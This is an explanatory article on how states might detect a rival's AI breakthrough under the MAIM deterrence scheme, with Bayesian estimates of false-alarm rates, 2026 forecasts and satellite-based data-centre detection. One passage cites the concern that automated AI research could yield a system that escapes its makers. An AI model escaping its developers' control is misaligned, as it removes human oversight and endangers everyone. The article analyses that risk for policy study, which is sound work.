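# False alarms in detecting a rival state's AI breakthrough

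## What an alarm about a rival's AI would be

Strategic warning is intelligence work meant to alert leaders to a danger while they can still act on it. Since 2025, writers on security have applied the idea to artificial intelligence. They worry that one state's laboratories might make an advance large enough to upset the balance of power, and that a rival, fearing this, might sabotage or even bomb the project. The rival must first conclude that the advance has happened. If that conclusion is wrong, it is a false alarm, and the rival may attack another country because of it. Most of the discussion concerns the United States and China, each of which would be watching the other.

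### What there is to detect

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A company trains such a model by running a learning algorithm over very large amounts of text, code and other data on many thousands of specialised chips at once. The chips sit in data centres, which need a lot of electricity and cooling. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), of the research organisation Center for AI Safety, write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the hardware for frontier development costs billions of dollars. They add that the buildings are so large, and give off so much heat, that a state could not easily put them underground to protect them from attack.

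Algorithms and the researchers who devise them are much harder to see. "Algorithm" here means both a model's design and its training method. A better algorithm gets more capability out of the same chips, so two data centres that look identical from a satellite can hold models of very different strength. An operator can also use the same data centre to train a new model one month and to answer customers' questions the next.

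A breakthrough here means an advance in AI that would give its owner a decisive or fast-growing advantage over rivals. Strategists most often discuss the automation of AI research itself. If AI systems could do all the work of designing their successors, each generation might arrive faster than the last, and a lead of a few months could widen into one that nobody could close. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from the AI-assisted research that laboratories already do, in which people still direct the work. The distinction is clear in theory, but in a laboratory it depends on how much the human staff still decide, and a company could in principle cross the line without any change in its chips or the power they draw.

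A large algorithmic gain would also count, such as a new model architecture that did with one data centre what had previously taken ten. So would a model far ahead of all others, whatever the cause. The last case depends on the size of the lead, and an analyst has to know the state of both countries' laboratories to measure it.

An outsider can't watch a rival's AI breakthrough happen the way it can watch a missile launch. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that nuclear deterrence held partly because each side tolerated the other's missiles but knew that a launch demanded a response, and could see a launch in time to react. AI development meets neither condition. Progress comes in small steps, and no single step plainly calls for a response. Even when the work is done openly, a rival may be unable to judge how dangerous the resulting system is. Analysts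 have to work from traces such as chip purchases, construction, published papers and the movements of scientists, all of which also have ordinary explanations.

### Why a state might decide in advance

The main reason is speed. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has speculated about AI doing "a decade’s worth of research in a year, or a month". Governments often take longer than a month to agree on a policy, let alone on an attack against a nuclear power. Hendrycks and Khoja report that most projections of how long automated research would need to produce overwhelming capability run from months to years, while David Abecassis, one of their critics, has argued for days to weeks. A cabinet that took the shorter figure seriously would want to settle most of its questions beforehand.

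Cyber sabotage usually depends on access that the attacker gained well before the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that cyber commands need little excuse to prepare attacks on data centres, since this is part of their ordinary mandate. Deterrence also depends on timing, because a threat can restrain a rival only if the rival has some idea of it before making the choice.

A pre-planned response is an action, anywhere from cyber sabotage to a military strike, that leaders approve in advance for use if a stated condition, the trigger, is met. The trigger might be evidence, such as proof that a rival laboratory has automated its research, or a probability, such as a judgement by the intelligence services that a breakthrough is 90% likely. In both cases, leaders debate whether to act before there is any urgency, and the quality of the evidence becomes the main safeguard when time is short.

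### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known scheme of this kind comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They assume that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give a state that held it alone a strategic monopoly on power. They argue that any major power would disable a rival's project before it got that far, and that because every power could expect the same treatment, each would hesitate to seek such a monopoly. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

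The sabotage would escalate from espionage and covert interference to open cyberattacks, and then to physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues say the development most worth deterring is an "intelligence recursion", in which fully automated AI research achieves a decade of progress in about a year. Hendrycks and Khoja later described the red line more concretely as a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation of AI with full autonomy.

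MAIM relies on pre-emption, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation for an attack that has already begun. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and they write that states would disrupt a project whenever they perceived it as an imminent threat. Perceiving a threat is therefore enough to trigger action, even if the alarm is false. The state acts on a forecast of what a rival's project will become, without the confirmation that an actual attack would provide.

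This relies heavily on observation. A state must know which projects its rival is running, where the computing for them takes place, and what that computing is for. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the last need and want states to "distinguish between destabilizing AI projects and acceptable use", so that nobody sabotages a data centre that merely runs a chatbot for consumers. They propose using espionage at first, and later inspections and other forms of verification, some of them carried out by AI. They are also reassured that chips are the main input to current development, since rivals can find a project that needs an enormous cluster of hardware. Finding the cluster, however, doesn't show whether it is serving customers or running AI systems that design their successors.

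### Arnold's objection

Jason Ross Arnold's criticism of MAIM in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) centres on observation. He accepts much of the reasoning behind the scheme and thinks it could work if states could observe one another well enough, but he doubts that they can, for four reasons.

The most basic difficulty is that states can count only poor proxies for progress. Chips, computing power and data centres matter a great deal, but so do new algorithms, new architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data, which outsiders cannot count. His main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which surprised American officials and developers. The next difficulty is speed. MAIM relies on a period when a rival's project is recognisable but unfinished, and sudden spurts of progress could end that period before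 spies had reported.

Arnold then counts the places a state would have to watch, which include at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models and several more in allied countries, each decentralised to some degree. China has many laboratories of its own. He thinks Chinese intelligence has the easier task at present, because Western companies have lax security, while Chinese firms have close ties to the state and are harder to penetrate. American analysts do have one advantage, since Chinese firms often release their models openly. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI-assisted verification to help once development becomes less centralised, but Arnold replies that these tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late.

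Finally, he argues that watching a rival is itself provocative. A spy who can tell how far a laboratory has got can often steal what it has made, and the laboratory's government can't be sure which the spy came to do. It will respond with more secrecy and counter-espionage, and perhaps with false information that understates its progress, leaving the other side with less reliable information.

To show how an error would unfold, Arnold imagines that the United States sees China stockpiling high-end chips. Washington concludes that China is surging ahead and activates its plans for sabotage, "unless they’re already automatically activated", and China retaliates. In fact China had been preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The example is well chosen because the analysts observe the stockpile correctly but misjudge its purpose, an error that better satellites would do little to prevent.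 A Chinese analyst could make the same mistake on seeing an American company build several vast data centres for a consumer product.

Arnold's essay does not estimate how often such mistakes would happen. The four problems it describes lead to different mistakes. Weak proxies can cause both false alarms and missed breakthroughs, since a rival may have many chips without a breakthrough or make one with few chips. Speed and dispersal mostly cause a state to miss breakthroughs, but a state that knows it is likely to miss them has a reason to act on weaker evidence, which can also lead to false alarms. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM.

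### Four outcomes and what they cost

A state watching its rival can be right or wrong in two ways each.

| Outcome | The rival has a breakthrough | The state concludes that it has | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarm | Yes | Yes | Sabotage may fail or merely delay the project; the rival may retaliate |
| False alarm | No | Yes | An attack on a project that posed no such danger, then retaliation and escalation |
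| Missed breakthrough | Yes | No, or too late | Lasting domination by the rival, or an AI system that nobody controls |
| Correct calm | No | No | The expense of watching, and continued doubt |

Acting on an alarm can fail or provoke retaliation even when the alarm is correct. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a rival can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere, and that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A state that acts on a false alarm runs the same risk of retaliation without removing any danger. It may even create a new danger, because a government that has lost a commercial data centre to sabotage has a strong reason to build its next one in secret.

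How harmful it would be to miss a breakthrough depends on what one believes about superintelligence. Arnold considers the harm existential, meaning that a country could permanently lose its power to resist. Hendrycks and Khoja add that automated research with little human oversight might produce a system that escapes its makers, in which case the rival's neighbours and allies would suffer along with everyone else. Wildeford and Delaney are less sure that domination would follow. When they wrote their essay, they put China about six months behind the United States, with capabilities advancing at a manageable pace. They also think that a lagging state could steal the leading model or protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep a deterrent. If they are right, missing a breakthrough for some months would be a serious but survivable setback, and the case for striking on doubtful evidence would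 be much weaker.

This disagreement matters because a state that demands stronger evidence will raise fewer false alarms but miss more breakthroughs. How often each outcome in the table would occur also depends on how rare breakthroughs are and how well the evidence distinguishes them from ordinary activity.

Arnold describes the choice as a frightened government with an ambiguous report would see it. It can wait for clarification, or it can attack, reasoning that even a war might be less bad than permanent subordination. He also describes how the fear could escalate. Each side suspects that the other will strike if it believes a breakthrough is near, so each has a motive to strike first, even if neither has made a breakthrough. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, have looked for ways to lower the stakes. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*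 proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) traces the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that whoever comes first will enjoy an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A country that expected to ride out a rival's success would have less reason to act on a doubtful alarm.

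### What governments are doing in 2026

The United States has made tracking foreign AI an official task. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies monitor "foreign frontier AI projects", according to researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its yearly survey of threats to the country on 18 March 2026, announcing it in *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*. The survey calls AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor" to the United States, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026).

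Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, found that the Department of Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, each weeks or months after the model's release. Remler blames what he calls an "analytical vacuum" in American and allied AI policy on the Western AI community, which has focused its research and regulation almost entirely on American developers. He recommends that the department publish an assessment within 72 hours of each Chinese release and report on China's whole AI industry twice a year. Classified assessments may be quicker and better, but a secret project would give analysts far less to examine than the models China's leading developers release for anyone to download.

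Members of Congress have proposed to fill part of the gap with the China AI Power Report Act. Three representatives introduced the House version on 21 November 2025, and Senators Husted and Warner introduced a Senate version on 7 August 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics. The Senate text would require the Secretaries of Commerce and State to report to Congress within 180 days of enactment and then annually for three years. They would count China's AI chips, project the next year's production, describe the computing capacity of the five most capable Chinese organisations, and give the locations and energy capacity of the data centres used for advanced AI. They would also evaluate each Chinese model that matters to national security for its ability to "substantially automate or accelerate" AI research, which is close to the red line that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. The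 report would also cover the Chinese Communist Party's own efforts to "reduce strategic surprise", for instance by making developers disclose information about their systems. The main report would be unclassified but could have a classified annex.

An annual report suits things that change slowly. It could give analysts the baseline they need to recognize an abnormal year of Chinese chip production, but a period of recursive self-improvement lasting a few months might begin and end between two reports. The bill requires reports but doesn't specify what should happen if one contains alarming news.

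It is not publicly known whether any state has adopted a trigger. Wildeford and Delaney, writing soon after the MAIM proposal appeared, judged that nations did not yet operate under clear MAIM principles. The American measures described above provide for watching and reporting but state no condition for attack. Much less is public about China. Arnold thinks it safe to assume that China monitors American laboratories, and Hendrycks and Khoja assume that its analysts are as alert to the stakes as American analysts are. The two governments have had few official occasions to tell each other what might trigger an attack. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, dates their last official dialogue on AI to May 2024. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to begin a new one in May 2026.

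## How likely an alarm is to be wrong

An intelligence service with good sources and careful analysts can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. How often it is wrong depends on the quality of its evidence and on how rare breakthroughs are, and people tend to overlook the rarity.

### From a signal to a probability

Suppose an intelligence service reviews its evidence about a rival once a year and decides whether to raise an alarm. Before looking at the evidence, its analysts think there is a 2% chance, called the prior, that the rival has made a breakthrough that year. The signal they look for appears in 90% of years with a breakthrough and 5% of years without one. All three numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and nobody could yet measure the 90%, because that would require a set of past breakthroughs to test the signal on.

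Out of 1,000 such years, 20 would have a breakthrough, and the signal would appear in 18 of those. It would also appear in 49 of the 980 years without a breakthrough. The service would therefore raise 67 alarms, of which 18 (about 27%) would be correct and 49 (about 73%) would be false. A minister who knows only that the system catches 90% of breakthroughs may well assume that today's alarm has a 90% chance of being correct, which is more than three times too high.

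Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer more quickly. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the signal is if there is a breakthrough than if there is none. Here that is 90% divided by 5%, or 18. The rule is:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

A probability of 2% means odds of 1 to 49. Multiplying by 18 gives odds of 18 to 49, which is 18 chances in 67, or about 27%.

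In this example, false alarms matter much more than misses. A signal that never missed a breakthrough would raise the 27% only to 29%, while one that appeared in 1% rather than 5% of years without a breakthrough would raise it to 65%. A service that wants to trust its alarms should therefore work hard to learn what a rival's ordinary activity looks like. If the rival can fake or suppress the signal, the likelihood ratio falls towards 1, at which point the signal carries no information.

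A year without the signal lowers the probability of a breakthrough from 2% to about 0.2%, because the signal is absent in 933 of the 1,000 years and only 2 of those 933 contain a breakthrough.

### When a second report counts

Suppose a second signal of the same strength arrives, and its errors are independent of the first's, meaning that a false alarm in one doesn't make a false alarm in the other more likely. The analysts multiply the odds by 18 again, which gives 324 to 49 and raises the probability from 27% to about 87%. If they instead check the second source and don't find the signal, the probability falls to under 4%.

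A report that copies an earlier one adds no evidence. If an allied service picks up a leak and passes it on as its own discovery, the copy would have arrived whether the leak was right or wrong, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 27%. Analysts who didn't notice the copying would wrongly raise the probability to 87%.

Most pairs of reports fall between these extremes. How much the second signal adds depends on how often it appears when the first has misled analysts. If it appears in half of those cases and in 90% of real breakthroughs, its likelihood ratio is only 1.8, and the two signals together give about a 40% probability of a real breakthrough.

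Two sources can be technically separate and still mislead in the same way. In Arnold's example of the misread chip stockpile, from AI Frontiers, customs records might show the chips and satellite images might show the new buildings. Both sources are accurate and neither copies the other, but the planned cloud service explains both, so the images do little to confirm what the records seemed to show. Corroboration would have to come from a source the cloud service would not affect, such as someone who knew what the chips were running.

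### When acting pays

Whether a 27% probability justifies a response depends on the stakes. Let W be the cost of the response, including any retaliation, and assume that the state pays it whether or not the alarm is true. Let L be the loss the state would suffer from a rival's breakthrough, and s the probability that the response prevents that loss. If the probability of a breakthrough is p, doing nothing costs pL on average. Acting costs W, plus (1 − s)pL for the cases in which the response fails. Acting is therefore cheaper when W is less than spL, which is the same as

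p > W/(sL)

If L is ten times W and the response works half the time, the threshold is 20%. The state should then act on its alarm, which has a 27% chance of being right, even though most such alarms are false.

Over the 1,000 imaginary years, this policy leaves the state 23W better off. The state loses 67W by responding 67 times, but nine of its 18 responses to real breakthroughs succeed and save 10W each, or 90W in all. In the other 49 responses, it attacks a rival that has made no breakthrough. Waiting for a second independent signal would leave the state about 62W better off, since it would respond only about 19 times, provided that the second signal arrived in time.

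The threshold moves a good deal with s and L:

| Loss from a missed breakthrough | Response works 90% of the time | Works 50% of the time | Works 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5W | 22% | 40% | 80% |
| 10W | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| 100W | 1.1% | 2% | 4% |
| 1,000W | 0.11% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Halving s, the chance of success, doubles the threshold. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a rival can rebuild a data centre or train elsewhere, which is a reason to think s is low. If L is 10W and s is one quarter, the state should not act on an alarm that has a 27% chance of being right.

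A very large L has the opposite effect. With L at 100W and s at one half, the threshold equals the 2% prior, so the state is on the verge of attacking before it has seen any signal. At 1,000W the threshold falls to 0.2%, just below the 0.21% probability that remains after a quiet year, so the state would attack every year, whatever its analysts reported. This is a danger in the debate about MAIM because Arnold describes the harm from missing a breakthrough as existential, and a government that assigns that harm an enormous value would attack without evidence.

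The weak point in this reasoning is that it lets L grow while W stays the same, even though attacking a nuclear power can also end in catastrophe. Suppose the response has a probability q of starting a war as bad for the state as the breakthrough would have been. W is then at least qL, so L cancels out and the threshold cannot fall below q/s. If q is 5% and s is one half, the threshold is at least 10%. If q is 20%, the threshold is at least 40%, and the state should not act at 27%. The threshold could be lower only if the government thought subordination much worse than a nuclear war. Arnold himself considers subordination not quite as bad as human extinction.

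The formula also favors attacking by assuming that a mistaken attack harms the attacker no more than a justified one. A state that sabotages a harmless project gives its rival a grievance and a new reason for secrecy, and may lose its allies' support. Suppose the state loses 2W by responding to a false alarm, with L at 10W and s at one half as before. It gains 4W on average by responding to a true one, so it breaks even when the alarm has a 33% chance of being true and should hold back at 27%. The formula also leaves out the harm to the rival and everyone else.

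Arnold counts "clear thresholds for action" among the first steps towards making MAIM workable. A threshold stated as a probability would depend on guesses about s, L and W, and Washington and Beijing have no particular reason to make the same guesses.

### False alarms over ten years

A system with a 5% chance of a false alarm each year has about a 40% chance of raising at least one over ten years without a breakthrough (1 − 0.95^10). If two states each run such a system and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over those ten years is 64%. If both states had also adopted the 20% threshold as a trigger, each of those alarms would set off an attack.

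The two systems might not be independent. In the spiral of pre-emption that Arnold fears, one state's false alarm could set off the other's, since preparations for sabotage are themselves alarming. This would make it more likely that both governments were alarmed at once, but it wouldn't change the chance of a first false alarm.

The chance of a false alarm also rises with the number of projects being watched. If a Chinese service watched twelve American laboratories separately, with a 5% yearly false-alarm rate for each and independent errors, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in any given year. To keep the yearly rate for the whole country at 5%, it would need a rate of about 0.4% for each laboratory.

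Requiring two independent signals cuts the yearly false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.25%. The chance of at least one false alarm in a decade falls to about 2.5% for one state and 5% for two, but the service misses 19% of real breakthroughs instead of 10%.

### What the forecasts of late 2026 do to the prior

The results so far depend heavily on the 2% prior. That prior suits an event that nobody expects soon, but some well-known forecasters now expect automated AI research very soon. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, gives new estimates from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. The forecasters' main milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which they say arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them think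 this will likely happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

A prior of 30% is a little below the bottom of that range. With that prior, the same signal, with its likelihood ratio of 18, raises the probability of a real breakthrough to about 89%, so only about 11% of alarms are false.

| Prior | After a quiet year | After one signal | After two independent signals |
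|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.05% | 8% | 62% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 27% | 87% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 67% | 97% |
| 30% | 4% | 89% | 99% |

If its threshold for attacking is still 20%, a state with a 30% prior would attack without any signal. The most valuable finding its analysts could then report is a year without an alarm, which would lower the probability to 4%.

The reliability of the forecasts therefore matters. The biggest influence on the November update was a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that one American company, Anthropic, was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months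 earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up of that size by November at less than 4%. Their simpler extrapolations don't all depend on METR's figure, and most point to a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

The same group changed its forecasts more than once in a year. Around the start of 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its members, wrote that events were moving somewhat slower than the *AI 2027* scenario and that the group's timelines had become "a bit longer still", according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In February Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By April Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to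 mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their timelines hadn't changed much, and the sharp revision came in November.

These are reasonable responses to new evidence, and the group deserves credit for grading itself in public. But a government that planned to act at a set probability of a rival breakthrough, and took its prior from such forecasts, could have crossed that threshold between August and November without learning anything new about its rival.

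Other forecasters are more cautious. In mid-2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus put the first general AI system in November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The median for a weaker version was September 2027. Both questions require a public announcement, so they would not count a secret system, which is what a rival's intelligence service most wants to find.

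Forecasts also create a risk of counting the same evidence twice. The November update already reflects METR's report. A Chinese analyst who took a prior from the update and then treated the report as new evidence of an American breakthrough would make the same mistake as an analyst who counted a copied report separately. With a prior of 30% and a likelihood ratio of 18, that mistake alone would raise the analyst's belief to 89%.

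### Whose breakthrough

These forecasts concern the first laboratory anywhere to reach a milestone. But an American analyst watching China needs to know how likely a Chinese laboratory is to reach it far enough ahead of the American ones to gain a decisive advantage.

The record suggests that this chance is much lower. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many test results, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap was always between four and fourteen months. Computing power is part of the reason. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

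Suppose there is a 60% chance that an American laboratory automates AI research in 2027, spread evenly at five percentage points a month, and that China follows exactly seven months later. China then does so in 2027 only if the Americans do by the end of May, which has a 25% chance. In each of those cases the Americans have already had the ability for seven months, so the chance that China surprises the United States is zero in this model. The real chance is higher, because lags vary and a new algorithm could put China ahead, but nobody can work it out from a general forecast of AI progress.

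The record is too short to settle how likely a Chinese lead is in any given year. Three years without one would happen 94% of the time if the yearly chance were 2%, and 51% of the time if it were 20%. An American analyst who chooses 2% is relying mostly on a judgement about chips and talent.

China's chances also depend on how far the Americans have got, because of theft. If an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the method behind it, and perhaps the model itself. An American analyst might put the prior probability that a Chinese project has succeeded at 2% while no American laboratory has done so, and at 30% once one has. The same report from China would then raise the probability to 27% in the first case and 89% in the second. The analyst therefore has to know what is happening in American laboratories, some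 of which may be keeping their results from their own government.

For a Chinese analyst watching the United States, however, a forecast for the first laboratory anywhere is close to a forecast for the Americans. With a prior of 60%, one signal raises the probability of a breakthrough to 96%. That figure depends on the forecast, and if the right prior were 5%, the same alarm would have only about an even chance of being true.

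### How far ahead

Once both governments expect automated research within a year or two, evidence that it has begun somewhere in the leading country is no longer very surprising. A lagging state needs to know how large the lead is and how fast it is growing. A lead of a given number of months represents more progress when research is faster. China's lag has averaged seven months since 2023. If progress ran at 1.7 times its old pace, the leader would cover in seven months what used to take about twelve. In the "intelligence recursion" that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, with a decade of progress in about a year, seven months would bring almost six years of progress at the old pace.

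Current measures of the lead disagree. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model 3% behind its American rivals on LiveBench, down from about 9% in May and 15% early in the year, according to *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

The gap looked far wider in cyberattack tests that British and American government institutes ran on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). One of the tests measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a complete working attack (NIST, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*).

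Part of the explanation is that the gap between two models' scores doesn't measure how far one is behind the other in time. Strong models get similar scores on a test that most of them do well on, and their scores differ more on a harder one. Even on LiveBench, only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese.

Estimates in months are more useful and agree more closely. They compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The comparison is a rough guide to China's position, since Chinese firms release many of their best models with open weights. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January 2026. The British institute estimated in July that open models trailed by four to seven months on cyberattack tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and thinks the gap has broadly held since. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*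 (2026) found that Moonshot's October model roughly matches an Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks.

All of these figures describe released models, and a laboratory can have a better one that it hasn't released. Even for released models, an estimated lead of four to seven months has an uncertainty of three months. That is a small error at the historical pace of progress, but if AI were producing a decade of progress in a year, three months would be equivalent to two and a half years. The analysts' estimate of the lead would therefore be least reliable during rapid progress, when their government would most want to act on it.

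## Signals from chips, buildings and electricity

A data centre is harder to hide than the AI model trained in it. A rival state can photograph the building by satellite, estimate its power use and track chip sales. Outsiders have become much better at this. In November 2025, Epoch AI's public directory of AI data centres covered an estimated 15% of the world's AI computing, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the figure at 46% on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI is a small research group that relied mostly on public sources, so an intelligence agency can presumably do more.

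### What satellite images show

Epoch AI's analysts look for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory. The cooling equipment is the most useful sign. AI chips give off so much heat that the machinery for removing it usually extends onto the roof or the ground around the building, in rows of rectangular units with fans on top. The backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a line beside the building. The substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables, while in China it is often inside a building with only the cables showing.

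The fans also give a rough idea of how much computing is inside. Epoch AI uses their number and size to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and from that how much power the computers can use. At Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. Epoch AI expects its estimates of how much power the computers can use to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time.

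Estimates based on cooling equipment can be badly wrong if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Its analysts found the mistake, but someone who already expected a rival to be racing ahead might have believed the number.

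Estimating computing capacity from power adds another error, because some chips do more work per watt than others. Researchers usually measure this capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) credits Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW for its computers. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* credits an American site in Chester, Virginia, with slightly more computing capacity, 88,000 H100-equivalents, on only 82 MW. An analyst who measured Horinger's power correctly but assumed that it held the same chips as Chester would estimate more than twice its actual computing capacity.

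Plain industrial buildings are the main look-alikes for data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse, and that a substation next to a data hall may serve another customer. But some data centres lack the usual visible signs. The standard Amazon Web Services building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

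A finished data centre may also be idle. The monitoring company SynMax flew a thermal camera over a 50 MW unit with a reported start date of October 2025. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* reports that cooling equipment covered the roof but was all cold, so the unit was not yet running. At Chester, Epoch AI could tell that one building was working because its turning fans had left coloured smears in the satellite image. A foreign state can rarely fly a drone over its rival's data centres, but thermal satellites are improving. SatVu launched one in March 2026 with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres.

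Images are still a better guide to progress than company announcements. Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its new site in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with an image from 3 April, which showed bare ground where part of the building was to stand. Khazna first promised the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase alone. A rival who relied on the press releases would have thought the project was more than a year further along than it was. Companies exaggerate to impress investors and customers, and this alone could cause a false alarm.

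### How small a site can be found

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) worked out how these marks fade as a data centre gets smaller. They were studying how to enforce a treaty limiting AI, but a state spying on a rival would search in much the same way. Their rule of thumb is that 1,000 H100-equivalents draw about 1 MW.

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling visible from outside | Where else such cooling is common |
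|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger commercial buildings |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A few outdoor air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because its cooling is unusually large for its building. The computers fit into roughly 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling is ordinary for a building of its size, and at 100, the whole data centre fits in a 12-metre container.

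The evidence that satellite searches work above 10 MW comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to tell data centres from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and none of those below. The four it missed had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

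Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10 MW limit rests on this single study. The study shows that a researcher can find data centres of that size, but more effort might reveal smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods. Small samples also make the results uncertain. A classifier that caught all of 30 large sites could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%, and one that normally caught a third of small sites would miss four in a row about a fifth of the time.

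For false alarms, however, the more important number is how often the classifier mistakes an ordinary building for a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report its hits and misses but not this rate. A program that flagged every building would also find every data centre above 10 MW. Without the false-positive rate, an analyst can't calculate the likelihood ratio, and so can't say how much a flagged building should raise suspicion.

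The Federation of American Scientists is less hopeful about searching from scratch. Its report concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and warns that analysts may miss even these without some idea of where to look, because the buildings can be too generic. Epoch AI usually starts from a news story, a permit or a company announcement and then turns to the images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers soon recognised the buildings because they resembled one already identified in Indiana. They would have no such news story to start from if a project were secret.

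### Electricity

Most buildings use more power by day than by night, but a data centre's computers run around the clock, so its load is high and nearly constant. Someone with an electricity company's records could search for that pattern.

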